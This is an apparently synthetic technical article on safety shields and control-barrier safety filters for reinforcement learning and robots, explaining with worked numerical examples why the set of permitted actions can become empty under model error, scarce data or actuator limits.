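# Robust and Probabilistic Shields under Model Error, and What They Do When No Action Is Safe Enough

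## What a shield computes and when it permits no action

A shield is a program that sits between a learned policy and the robot or simulated agent it controls. It allows only actions judged safe enough under a model of the environment. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. A reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each, and shifting towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Nothing in this procedure prevents the algorithm from trying an action that wrecks the robot. A shield restricts which actions can be taken, both during learning and when the policy is later put to use.

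Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the technique into reinforcement learning for cases where a violation must never happen. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, extended it to environments with chance, where the shield tolerates a small probability of violation, and tested it on the game Pac-Man and on warehouse service robots. More recent shields don't need known probabilities because they estimate them from data. Chance and estimation create a difficulty that the original shields did not have, because the calculation can leave no action that is safe enough while the robot still has to do something.

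### The model, the specification and two kinds of shield

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states with an initial state, a set of actions, and the probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a delivery drone flying over a grid of city blocks. The states are the grid cells, and the actions are the four compass directions. Wind makes the outcome uncertain, so from one cell the action "north" takes the drone to the free cell ahead with probability p and into a building with probability 1 − p. The model needs only the features that affect safety. It can leave out the drone's destination and the air temperature, and such omissions often make the calculation feasible.

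A safety specification divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Researchers usually write it in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". A formula expresses safety if every run that violates it has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates it. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this beginning a bad prefix. "A collision never happens" and "every request gets an answer within five time units" are safety formulas. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not, because at any finite moment the drone may still arrive. An automaton can detect bad prefixes, and once the model's state includes the automaton's state, violating the formula means reaching an unsafe state.

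A pre-shield acts before the policy chooses. It computes the permitted set, the actions it allows in the current state, and the policy picks from that set. A post-shield acts after the policy chooses, passing on a safe action and replacing an unsafe one. Its advantage is that it works with a finished policy that cannot be retrained. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. The two designs contain much the same information. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) turn a post-shield into a pre-shield by permitting only the choices it leaves unchanged, and turn a pre-shield into a post-shield by adding a rule for replacing actions outside the permitted set. When no action is safe enough, both designs fail because the permitted set is empty and the post-shield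 has no safe action to substitute.

### The risk of an action and the threshold rule

The risk of an action is the lowest achievable probability of a later violation once the agent has taken that action. "Lowest achievable" means that the agent acts as safely as it can from the next step on. Over a horizon of h steps, a recursion gives the risk r and the lowest risk v available in a state:

r(s, a, h) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′

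v(s, h) = 1 if s is unsafe; otherwise v(s, 0) = 0, and v(s, h) is the smallest r(s, a, h) over all actions a

The calculation starts from the end of the horizon and works backwards, and its running time grows linearly with the number of states, actions and steps. For an unlimited horizon, h drops out of the equations and v is their smallest non-negative solution. The shield then applies a single rule, with a threshold θ for the largest risk it tolerates in a state:

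permitted set in s = all actions a with r(s, a, h) ≤ θ

Many papers write the same rule the other way round, as a probability of staying safe of at least 1 − θ.

Koenighofer and colleagues show the effect of θ in a simulation where wind pushes the drone off course with probability 0.05 per move and the horizon is 20 steps. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings. With θ at 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between them but kept a little farther away from them. With θ at 0, it flew around them and earned less reward. Lower values of θ resulted in fewer violations during training.

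The horizon matters as much as the threshold. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) built a test environment, "crossroads", where the agent's first choice commits it to one of two roads for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but can end in an unsafe state. At every horizon they tried up to 75 steps, the final policy had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe run, the same as with no shield. At 100 steps, the chance was 0.0% and the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. If the horizon is too short, the agent can commit itself before the shield's calculation includes the danger, and by the time the calculation does include it, there may be no good action left.

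A very long horizon causes the opposite problem. If every step carries an unavoidable chance of failure, however small, then failure is certain over unlimited time, so every action has risk 1 and the shield permits no action in any state. Designers therefore often set h to a meaningful value, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

### Why zero risk is simpler than a small risk

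Unlike other shields, a shield that tolerates no risk (θ = 0) always permits at least one action, provided that its model is exact, its horizon is unlimited and the agent starts in a state whose lowest risk is 0. Some action in that state has risk 0. Because this risk is a weighted average of the lowest risks of the next states, and none of those can be negative, every next state that can occur must also have lowest risk 0. The shield therefore permits at least one action there too, and the same argument applies at every later step.

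Alshiekh and colleagues proved the result by treating the environment as an opponent that may choose any outcome the model allows. The "winning region" is the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation whatever the opponent does, and a shield that keeps the agent inside it always has an action to permit. The proof requires only that the model include everything the environment can do, and it uses no probabilities. A violation under such a shield therefore shows that the environment did something the model excluded. The unlimited horizon matters because an action without risk over h steps guarantees only that the next state is free of risk over h − 1 steps, and the danger may come one step later.

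Zero risk is often unachievable. A drone that shares its airspace with erratic aircraft cannot rule out every collision, so it may have no winning region to start from. An action's risk is an average over its possible outcomes. If that average is zero, every possible outcome has zero risk, but an average of at most a positive θ still allows some very bad outcomes. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.04 to a patch of ice at the top of a staircase, where the robot will fall whatever it does, and otherwise to safe floor. The action's risk is 0.04, so a shield with θ = 0.05 permits it. If the robot ends up on the ice, every action has risk 1 and the shield permits none, even though the model was exact and the calculation correct.

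Milder cases are more likely. If an action has risk at most θ, it can lead with probability up to θ/v to a state where every action has risk at least v. For θ = 0.05, an action that barely passes the test can lead half the time to a state where every action has risk at least 0.10.

Most practical shields are memoryless, meaning that they use only the current state and don't account for risks already taken in the run. Such a shield applies the full test again in the new state, although the action that led there passed because that state was one of its less likely or less favourable outcomes. It can also permit a small risk at every step until the total is large, so some shields use a limit p on the probability of a violation over the whole run. Heck and colleagues show that when p is zero, a single shield can make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged, but that for any p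 strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield does both.

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) prove their guarantee assuming that at least one action meets the threshold in every state, and remark that otherwise no shield exists. In states where no action meets the threshold, their software permits the action closest to the threshold and others near it. Jansen and colleagues avoid the problem by using a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available.

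### Four causes of an empty set

The threshold test returns the same empty set for quite different reasons, and the reason decides what would help.

A shield may permit no action because every action really is dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. Past a certain point, no action can keep it from going over, even if the shield's model is perfect. Galesloot and colleagues' test problems include randomly generated MDPs in which many actions carry some chance of eventually leading into a trap, so a fully safe policy may not exist. In a state where the danger is real, more data cannot add actions to the permitted set. The agent can only limit the damage or avoid reaching that state next time.

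A shield may permit no action because it has too little data. Shields that learn their model from observations often use an interval MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds. A robust shield assesses an action by its worst-case risk, meaning its risk under the least favourable model consistent with the data, while an optimistic shield uses the most favourable one. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the application tolerates 20%, so the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield permits it. They point out that the robust test does not distinguish between an action known to be risky and one that has hardly been tried. In their experiments, the robust shields found no action below the threshold in most situations until the first model update, after 1,000 training episodes. With the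 same lack of data, the optimistic shields classified almost all actions as safe.

A disturbance may be larger than the model assumes. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow, with a valve that has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The model assumes an inflow of at most 2 litres per second, so the shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. If the valve opens at 93 litres and 3 litres flow in during the first second, the level reaches 96. Leaving the valve open for the remaining two seconds could bring the tank to 100 litres and overflow it, but closing it would break the three-second rule. A shield that recalculates from the new level then has no action to permit, even though every earlier decision was right under the assumed bound.

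Finally, the model may be wrong in ways that no bound on a disturbance describes. Brorholt and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues both assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and lacks only their probabilities. A transition the designer leaves out has probability zero in every model under consideration, however wide the intervals for the other transitions are. The guarantee of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues likewise holds only if the set of models contains the true one. An error of this kind can empty the permitted set even when a safe action exists, as when a map still shows a wall that builders have removed. It can also let the agent enter a dangerous state that the model lists as harmless. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the shield, because the guarantee covers only environments that conform to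 the model, so the shield permits every action after observing such behaviour.

A disturbance beyond its bound is, strictly speaking, also a modelling error. It is worth distinguishing from errors in the model's structure because a larger bound fixes it, while structural errors require new states or transitions.

### A junction with three options

A small example with invented numbers shows how the causes can combine. A delivery robot leaves its depot, and with probability 0.5 its route takes it to a junction; otherwise it finishes without risk. At the junction it can creep forward, take the aisle or take the ramp. The run ends after any of the three, so the risk of each option is its failure probability, which the designer knows only from earlier trials. The 95% intervals come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses only the number of failures and the number of trials.

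| Option | Failures in trials | Observed failure rate | 95% interval (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creep | 0 in 30 | 0 | 0 to 0.116 |
| Aisle | 70 in 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.055 to 0.088 |
| Ramp | 30 in 200 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.21 |

With θ = 0.05, a robust shield permits no action, because it compares the upper ends of the intervals with θ, and all three (0.116, 0.088 and 0.21) exceed it. An optimistic shield uses the lower ends and permits only creeping.

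The aisle and the ramp fail because they are dangerous, with even the lower ends of their intervals above 0.05. Creeping fails because there is too little data. It has never gone wrong, but thirty trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in nine, so its worst-case risk is higher than that of the aisle, which has gone wrong seventy times. These counts do not settle whether the junction has a safe action. They also describe only the conditions of the trials, so if the robot now carries a heavier load or the floor is wet, the true failure rates may lie outside all three intervals.

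The robust shield also lets the robot reach the junction. The aisle has the lowest worst-case risk there, 0.088, so the worst-case risk of leaving the depot is 0.5 × 0.088 = 0.044, which is below θ. The shield therefore permits the departure, and in half of all runs the robot arrives at the junction, where the shield permits no action.

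## How estimated probabilities make a shield block safe actions

In the junction example, creeping forward had never failed in thirty trials, yet the robust shield blocked it because thirty trials were too few to rule out a failure rate of 0.116. A shield that learns its whole model from data allows for the same kind of uncertainty in every transition, then combines the results over many steps. Each stage of the calculation adds some caution, and the combined effect can block an action whose true risk is well below the threshold.

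### From counts to permitted actions

Galesloot and colleagues build such a shield from a table of counts. Suppose the data record N uses of action a in state s, k of which led to a particular next state. They estimate the probability of that transition as (k + α − 1)/(N + m(α − 1)), a smoothed version of the observed frequency k/N. Here m is the number of possible next states, and α is a constant between 2 and 10 in their experiments. Smoothing pulls the estimate towards equal probabilities for all m next states, so a handful of observations cannot push it to 0 or 1.

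The next step puts an interval around the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, gives the half-width

η = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

where δ is the error probability, the chance that the interval misses the true value. The interval runs from the estimate minus η to the estimate plus η, within the limits of 0 and 1. Strictly, the inequality covers an interval centred on the observed frequency, and smoothing moves the centre. The shift shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the half-width only in proportion to 1/√N, so the discrepancy matters mainly for small counts.

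Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson method instead, which works from the exact distribution of the number of successes in N trials. Its upper bound is the probability at which seeing k or fewer successes would have a chance of only δ/2, and its lower bound is the probability at which seeing k or more would have that chance:

lower bound = Beta⁻¹(δ/2; k, N − k + 1), or 0 if k = 0

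upper bound = Beta⁻¹(1 − δ/2; k + 1, N − k), or 1 if k = N

Here Beta⁻¹(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a share q of its probability. If k = 0, the upper bound simplifies to 1 − (δ/2)^(1/N).

A guarantee for the whole model requires every interval to contain its true transition probability. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval fails to do so is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities. To keep the total error probability within δ over n transitions, designers therefore usually allow each interval an error probability of δ/n. The resulting interval MDP contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − δ.

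The worst-case risk follows from the recursion for known probabilities. The rule for v, the lowest risk available in a state, stays the same, and the rule for r gains a maximisation:

r(s, a, h) = the largest value of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′, h − 1) over all distributions T within the intervals

Researchers often describe this as a game in which the agent picks the action and an adversary picks the distribution. The adversary's best move is easy to compute. The adversary gives every next state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper bounds.

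Suppose a step can end in a fall (risk 1, probability 0 to 0.1), on ice (risk 0.3, probability 0.1 to 0.3) or on safe floor (risk 0, probability 0.6 to 0.9). The lower bounds sum to 0.7. In the worst case, the remaining 0.3 raises the probability of a fall to 0.1 and of ice to 0.3, so the risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.19. If the point estimates are 0.02, 0.18 and 0.80, the estimated risk is 0.074. With θ = 0.1, a shield that uses the point estimates would permit the step, but a robust shield would block it.

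### How many trials a safe action needs

The simplest case is an action that either fails at once or succeeds, and that has never failed. The number of trials it needs before its upper bound drops to θ depends heavily on the method:

| Threshold θ | Intervals sharing an error probability of 0.05 | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 72 | 738 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 207 | 2,120 |
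| 0.01 | 1 | 368 | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,055 | 52,984 |

Sharing the error probability over a thousand transitions roughly triples the data requirement, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions. The threshold θ has a larger effect. With no failures, the Clopper-Pearson requirement grows in proportion to 1/θ and the Hoeffding requirement in proportion to 1/θ². The Hoeffding requirement grows faster because Hoeffding's half-width is the same whether an outcome occurs half the time or never, although frequencies near 0 vary much less from sample to sample.

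General comparisons make the choice of method look minor. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compared the methods in the least favourable case, an observed frequency of one half. Replacing Hoeffding with Clopper-Pearson in that case reduced the samples needed by a factor of between 1.20 and 1.44. Shields mostly guard against rare failures, for which the factor is ten or more.

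Smoothing also increases the number of trials needed. With α = 5 and two possible outcomes, 72 trials without a failure give a smoothed failure estimate of 4/80 = 0.05, which reaches the threshold before any margin is added. Adding smoothing to the Hoeffding margin raises the requirement from 738 trials to 890.

The choice of interval method can even change the apparent reason for an empty set. With θ = 0.05, the Clopper-Pearson interval showed that the aisle at the junction was too dangerous. The Hoeffding interval from the same trials is 0.027 to 0.113, which contains θ, so the aisle may be too dangerous or may just need more trials. An optimistic shield using this interval would permit the aisle.

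Designers can also save data by estimating fewer probabilities. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that an action with one possible next state needs no estimate and an action with two needs only one. No estimates are needed where the transition graph alone determines whether the agent can reach the states in question. They also merge chains of states into single steps. On nine test problems, all their improvements together matched the precision of the standard method with between half and less than a hundredth of the data. In a Pacman model, they needed 99 samples instead of 1,560. These figures are for estimating one probability from the initial state. A shield needs a risk for every action in every state where it might have to intervene, so fewer states can be merged and the savings would probably be smaller.

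All these sample sizes assume that the designer fixes N in advance. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee breaks if the designer instead collects data, checks whether the action passes, and collects more if it does not. If the designer computes a 95% confidence interval after 100 trials and another after 200, the chance that at least one of them is wrong may exceed 5%. If the checking continues forever, then for some true probabilities a standard interval is certain to miss the true value at some point. A designer who stops when the result looks good may stop at a point where the interval is wrong.

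Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however long the series runs. These intervals are only slightly wider, and their software needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous sound method. They also report finding no case where existing Hoeffding-based programs reliably failed, because the Hoeffding margin is so generous. The problem arises for shields that update their intervals during operation, but not for a fixed dataset that the designer analyses once.

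### Small errors over many steps

A confidence interval that looks narrow for a single step can be far too wide for a whole run. Suppose a robot repeats the same manoeuvre 100 times, and each repetition fails with probability 0.0005. The true risk of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ = 0.049, just under a threshold of 0.05. If the data contain two failures in 3,600 trials, about what one would expect at that rate, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is about 0.002 per step. Over 100 steps, this bound gives an estimated risk of 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 0.18, more than three times the threshold, so the shield blocks a safe action.

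More data would eventually let the shield allow the manoeuvre, but the amount needed depends on how close the true risk is to the threshold. The upper bound on the risk must fall to 0.000513 per step. If the manoeuvre never failed, 7,192 trials would be enough. If its true failure rate were 0.0005, the bound could exceed that rate by only 0.000013, which would take roughly 12 million trials to achieve. In practice, a robust shield will keep blocking actions whose risk is only slightly below θ.

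The recursion makes the risk estimate even more conservative when the steps pass through different states. Suppose a robot has completed 1,843 runs along a fixed route of 100 states without a failure. Treating each run as one trial gives an upper bound of 0.002 on the risk of the route. An interval MDP instead uses the same runs to estimate the risk in each state separately, with 1,843 trials per state. Dividing the error probability among the 100 estimates raises the upper bound for each state to 0.0045. The recursion uses this upper bound in every state, which gives a worst-case risk of 0.36 for the route.

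Both figures are valid bounds from the same data. The model's bound is looser, but the model can also assess routes the robot has never taken, while a count of completed runs applies only to the route that produced it. Merging chains of transitions, as Meggendorfer and colleagues do, removes part of this looseness where the agent has no real choice along the chain.

### Worst cases that cannot occur together

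An interval MDP lets the adversary choose the distribution separately for each state and action, but the unknown quantities are often linked. Suppose a drone meets a gust with probability 0.10 in every cell of its map. The gust comes from the west with probability w and from the east with probability 0.10 − w, and the designer knows only that w lies between 0.02 and 0.08. The route passes through one cell where a west gust is fatal and another where an east gust is fatal.

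No single value of w makes both cells dangerous. The route's risk is highest when w is 0.02 or 0.08, at 1 − 0.98 × 0.92 = 0.098. The adversary in an interval MDP can use a different w in each cell, with mostly west gusts in the first and mostly east gusts in the second, which raises the risk to 1 − 0.92² = 0.154. With θ = 0.10, the shield therefore blocks the route, even though its risk is below the threshold for every possible value of w.

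This independence is called (s,a)-rectangularity. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the alternatives, in which the adversary must link its choices across the actions of a state or across the whole model. These alternatives give less conservative results but are harder to compute. Designers accept the independence mainly to avoid this harder computation, since a model checker can then solve the recursion with standard methods.

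The extra caution comes from combining incompatible assumptions about different places. The adversary may also use a different distribution each time a state is visited, although the real probability stays the same, but this is less of a problem. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, reports that it makes no difference to the best worst-case reward when the uncertainty is separate for each state and action. A similar result holds for the probability of reaching a set of states in interval Markov chains, which are interval MDPs without a choice of action.

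The usual method also adds some caution within a single action, because it estimates each next state's probability separately and then combines the bounds. Kueffner and colleagues developed a test that bounds the weighted average in the recursion without estimating the individual probabilities. In their comparison, it was always among the most precise methods and sometimes gave narrower bounds than Clopper-Pearson intervals that were valid at only one point in time.

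### Transitions that never appear in the data

Counts alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. After 72 trials without a fall, the probability of a fall could still be as high as 0.05. This adds a limited amount to the risk over a few steps, but it can completely change the risk over an unlimited horizon. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate this with a coin tossed until it shows heads. If heads has any chance, it will eventually appear, and if it has none, it never will, but no finite series of tails can distinguish the two cases. A robust shield treats any per-step chance of failure that it cannot rule out as real, so every action again has risk 1 over an endless run.

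One solution, used by Galesloot and colleagues and Brorholt and colleagues, is to assume a known transition graph, which lists every possible transition. Both groups also give the probability of each listed transition a tiny positive lower bound, 10⁻⁸ in their experiments. The adversary therefore cannot trap the agent forever by removing a way out that the designer knows exists.

The other solution is to assume a minimum probability p_min for every transition that can occur. The designer adds up the lower bounds on the probabilities of all the next states seen so far. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, any unseen transition would have a probability below p_min, so the shield can treat the list of next states as complete with the stated confidence. If an action has led to the same state every time and p_min is 0.01, this takes 368 trials at an error probability of 0.05. Hamel-De le Court and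 colleagues test their shields under both assumptions. Without a known graph, they must allow for a transition between every pair of states under every action, so each transition gets a smaller share of the error probability.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on the system. Kueffner and colleagues note that a minimum probability is often easy to read off a written model or to derive from known reaction rates in chemistry. For hardware faults, engineers may know what can go wrong but not how rarely it happens. Assuming too high a minimum is dangerous. If a fall has probability 0.001 and the designer assumed a minimum of 0.01, there is a 69% chance that 368 trials include no fall, in which case the shield would treat falling as impossible.

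### A shield from a fixed dataset

The study by Galesloot and colleagues shows how these methods perform when no more data can be collected. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm computes a new policy from a fixed dataset collected with an older one, the baseline policy. Methods for "safe policy improvement" aim to ensure, with high probability, that the new policy earns at least nearly as much reward as the baseline. Here "safe" refers only to reward. One such method, SPIBB, copies the baseline wherever an action appears too rarely in the data, including any dangerous behavior.

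Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding intervals to compute a robust shield from the dataset. They remove the blocked actions from the baseline policy and spread the probability of those actions equally over the permitted ones, then let SPIBB improve the policy using only permitted actions. They also add the shield to DUIPI, a method that lowers the estimated value of actions with uncertain outcomes. The specification requires the agent to reach a target state before it enters any unsafe state, so never reaching a target also counts as a violation.

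They tested both methods, with and without the shield, on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | States | Task | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | Reach a goal and avoid five traps | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | Keep a boat near the edge of a waterfall without going over | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | Cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole | 0.2 |
| Pacman | 117,649 | Cross a maze and avoid two randomly moving ghosts | 0.01 |

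Every experiment used a total error probability of 0.1 and ran 1,000 times, each time with a fresh dataset. The reported results are the average reward across all runs and the average reward of the ten worst runs (the worst 1%).

With small datasets, the shielded versions did better on average than the unshielded ones, and the gain was generally larger in the worst 1% of runs. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs earned more than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With large datasets, both versions earned similar rewards, so the shield did not prevent near-optimal policies. In Frozen Lake, the shielded methods trained on small datasets learned policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The shield permitted only actions from which the agent could still reach the goal with sufficient probability, but it did not require the agent to go there.

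Two features of the experiments limit what one can infer about safety. The baselines were deliberately poor policies that chose actions at random half the time, and 95% of the time in Wet Chicken. A shield has more to correct in such a policy than in one an operator already trusts. The study also measures safety mainly through reward. Only unsafe states carry negative rewards in these benchmarks, so a policy with a negative average must sometimes fail, but one with a positive average may fail too, because rewards for success can outweigh occasional failures.

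More data narrowed the intervals and lowered the worst-case risks, so the fixed threshold θ allowed more actions. In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline earned less as the dataset grew because it regained risky actions that the shield had blocked earlier. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen values of θ that worked well for small datasets, but a value that leaves enough actions when data are scarce may be too lenient when there are more data.

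Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield permits has a true risk of at most θ. This holds for datasets of any size because the intervals widen to account for scarce data. With δ = 0.1, however, the guarantee could fail for about 100 of the 1,000 datasets. The theorem therefore does not imply the good results in the ten worst runs, which are an experimental finding.

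The guarantee also covers each action separately, because the memoryless shield ignores risk already taken. If a policy takes ten actions that each have a 0.05 chance of immediate failure, its total risk is about 0.40, although each action meets a threshold of 0.05.

The theorem's assumption that no permitted set is empty is hard to satisfy in Pacman. The model has more than 400,000 transitions, even counting only one for each state and action. If an error probability of 0.1 is divided among them, a Hoeffding half-width of 0.01 requires at least 79,000 observations of the same action in the same state. With fewer observations, no action can pass the test when a ghost could catch the agent on the next step whatever the agent does. The software then uses its rule for empty sets, which the theorem does not cover. The published results do not show how often this happened, so we cannot tell how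 much of the benefit came from the threshold test and how much from the rule that replaces it.

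## How disturbances and model uncertainty exhaust a robot's control limits

A shield for an MDP chooses from a short list of actions, but a robot's motors and brakes accept a continuous range of inputs. In continuous control, the counterpart of a shield is a safety filter, which changes another controller's proposed input as little as possible to satisfy the safety constraints. The permitted set contains every input that satisfies them. This set can be empty because data is scarce, as in an interval MDP, or because the actuators, which turn commands into forces, are too weak. If a gust pushes harder than the brakes can resist, the filter has no safe input, even if the designer has an accurate model of the wind.

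### When a permitted input exists

Many safety filters use a control barrier function h, which gives each state a number that is non-negative in the safe region. The filter permits only inputs for which

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The constant α is the barrier rate. Deep inside the safe region h can fall quickly, but at h = 0 it cannot fall at all, so a robot that starts in the safe region stays there.

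Suppose the model gives the rate of change of h as F + G·u + P·δ, where u is the input, δ is the disturbance, and F, G and P depend on the state. The designer assumes that δ never exceeds a disturbance bound w, and the actuators can supply inputs up to a size u_max. Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, call h robust if every safe state has an input within the actuator limits that satisfies the constraint for every disturbance within the bound. The filter need not check infinitely many disturbances, because the worst one lowers the rate of change of h by w‖P‖, where ‖P‖ is the length of P. The constraint becomes

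F + G·u + αh ≥ w‖P‖

The actuators can add at most u_max‖G‖ to the left side, so a permitted input exists exactly when

F + u_max‖G‖ + αh ≥ w‖P‖

The worst-case margin on the right must not exceed the most that the actuators can supply on the left. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the optimisation behind its robust filter always has a solution when inputs are unconstrained. As long as the input affects h, a large enough input can offset any fixed margin.

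### A robot braking in front of a wall

A robot drives straight at a wall. Its distance to the wall is d, its speed is v and its acceleration is u, so braking means a negative u. The actuator limit is 2 m/s², and a disturbance such as a slope can add up to w to the acceleration. The barrier is

h = d − v²/(2b), with b = 1.5 m/s²

The second term is the distance the robot needs to stop at a steady 1.5 m/s², so h is the distance left over after such a stop. Working out the rate of change of h and inserting the worst disturbance turns the constraint into a demand for braking:

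−u ≥ b + w − αbh/v

At h = 0 the last term vanishes, and a permitted input exists only if 2 ≥ 1.5 + w, so the robot can tolerate disturbances of up to 0.5 m/s². With w = 0.6, v = 1 m/s and α = 1 per second, whenever h is below 0.067 m the filter requires more than 2 m/s² of braking and the permitted set is empty.

The robot can sometimes avoid a crash even when the set is empty. Against the worst disturbance, full braking still decelerates it at 1.4 m/s², so from 1 m/s it stops within 0.357 m, which corresponds to h = 0.024 m. When h is between 0.024 and 0.067 m, the filter permits nothing, although full braking would stop the robot in time. At 3 m/s, the filter can instead permit braking when it is too late to guarantee a stop. The set is empty only below h = 0.2 m, which is 3.2 m from the wall, but a worst-case stop takes 3.21 m. At exactly 3.2 m, the filter still permits full braking,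 but the robot can hit the wall.

Both errors arise because the barrier assumes a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², which the robot cannot guarantee when w is 0.6. Setting b to 1.4 fixes both. The condition at h = 0 becomes 2 ≥ 1.4 + 0.6, which holds at every speed, but the stopping distance in the barrier increases by 7%. Freire and colleagues construct barriers with this property for a broad class of systems, so the filter's optimisation always has a solution as long as the disturbance stays within its bound.

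*BRACE* (Choi, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the largest tolerable disturbance. At each safe state, it divides the control authority left over without any disturbance by the disturbance's effect on h, then takes the smallest ratio over all safe states. Below this threshold, every safe state has a permitted input, but above it, a disturbance in some direction leaves at least one safe state with none. The threshold, which is 0.5 m/s² for the braking robot, depends only on the model, the barrier and the actuators, so a better controller cannot raise it.

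Where the permitted set is empty depends on the direction of the disturbance. In an example from Choi and colleagues, the robot's velocity is the sum of a control input of up to 2 and a wind of 2.75, the barrier is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and α is 2. If the speeds are in metres per second, the permitted set is empty within 0.375 m of an obstacle on the side where the wind pushes the robot towards it. On the opposite side, the wind pushes the robot away, so no such zone exists. A controller that must follow a fixed path through the zone will fail there, but a planner that accounts for the wind can choose another path.

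Their simulations support this. In a corridor with wind forces of 0.2 to 0.4 times a small drone's weight, a controller that followed a fixed path while compensating for the estimated wind succeeded in 66.8% of runs. A learned planner that could change the path but had no wind estimate succeeded in 87.0%. BRACE, which uses the wind estimate to change the path, succeeded in nearly all of them.

They also flew a real drone in 80 trials, using leaf blowers to create wind with a force of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 times the drone's weight. With the blowers on opposite sides, BRACE reached the goal in 16 of 20 trials, against 11 of 20 for the planner without a wind estimate. With both on the same side, BRACE succeeded in 13 of 20 and the other planner in 5 of 20. Only the same-side difference is statistically significant. The obstacles were virtual, and BRACE's four to seven failures in 20 trials are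 far too many for a drone near real walls. The method also gives no safety guarantee in advance.

### How prediction error accumulates

A barrier filter uses only the current state, whereas a predictive controller plans many steps ahead, and the robot may drift from that plan. The controller therefore tightens its constraints, keeping each point on the planned path away from every wall by the largest error that could have built up by then.

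Suppose an error in the robot's sideways position grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, and each step adds a new disturbance of up to 0.02 m. After k steps the error can be as large as

e(k) = 0.2 × (1.1ᵏ − 1) metres

In a corridor of half-width 1 m, the plan may use only positions within 1 − e(k) metres of the centre line, where e(k) is the error at step k. The error reaches 0.32 m at step 10 and 0.91 m at step 18. At step 19 it is 1.02 m, more than the half-width, so the tightened constraint permits no position. If the errors added up without each one growing, this would not happen until step 51.

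The calculation is so pessimistic because it assumes the robot never corrects its course. With a feedback controller that multiplies the existing error by 0.8 at each step, the error can never exceed 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.1 m, and the plan keeps 0.9 m on each side however long the planning horizon is. Freire and colleagues rely on a more general form of this effect. Under their stabilising controller, the initial deviation fades with time, and the remaining deviation depends only on the largest disturbance.

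Feedback uses part of the actuators' capacity, so the planner has to hold some in reserve. Reducing the error's growth factor from 1.1 to 0.8 per step requires a correction of 0.3 times the error, or 0.03 m per step when the error is at its 0.1 m limit. If the planner chooses manoeuvres that need full power, the feedback cannot deliver this correction and the error can exceed the limit.

Filters that check only the current state avoid much of this problem. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) compares a filter that evaluates the current state 200 times per second with a predictive controller that constrains a predicted final state 20 times per second. The filter can react sooner and depends less on accurate prediction, but in a hardware run its barrier value briefly became negative, and only an extra physical margin prevented a collision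 while the filter recovered.

### Constraints that compete for one motor

More powerful actuators do not always help. In *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, Fikri (2026) simulates a two-wheeled balancing robot that must stay within 8 cm of its starting point and tilt no more than 0.25 radians either way. A single wheel torque has to satisfy all these constraints.

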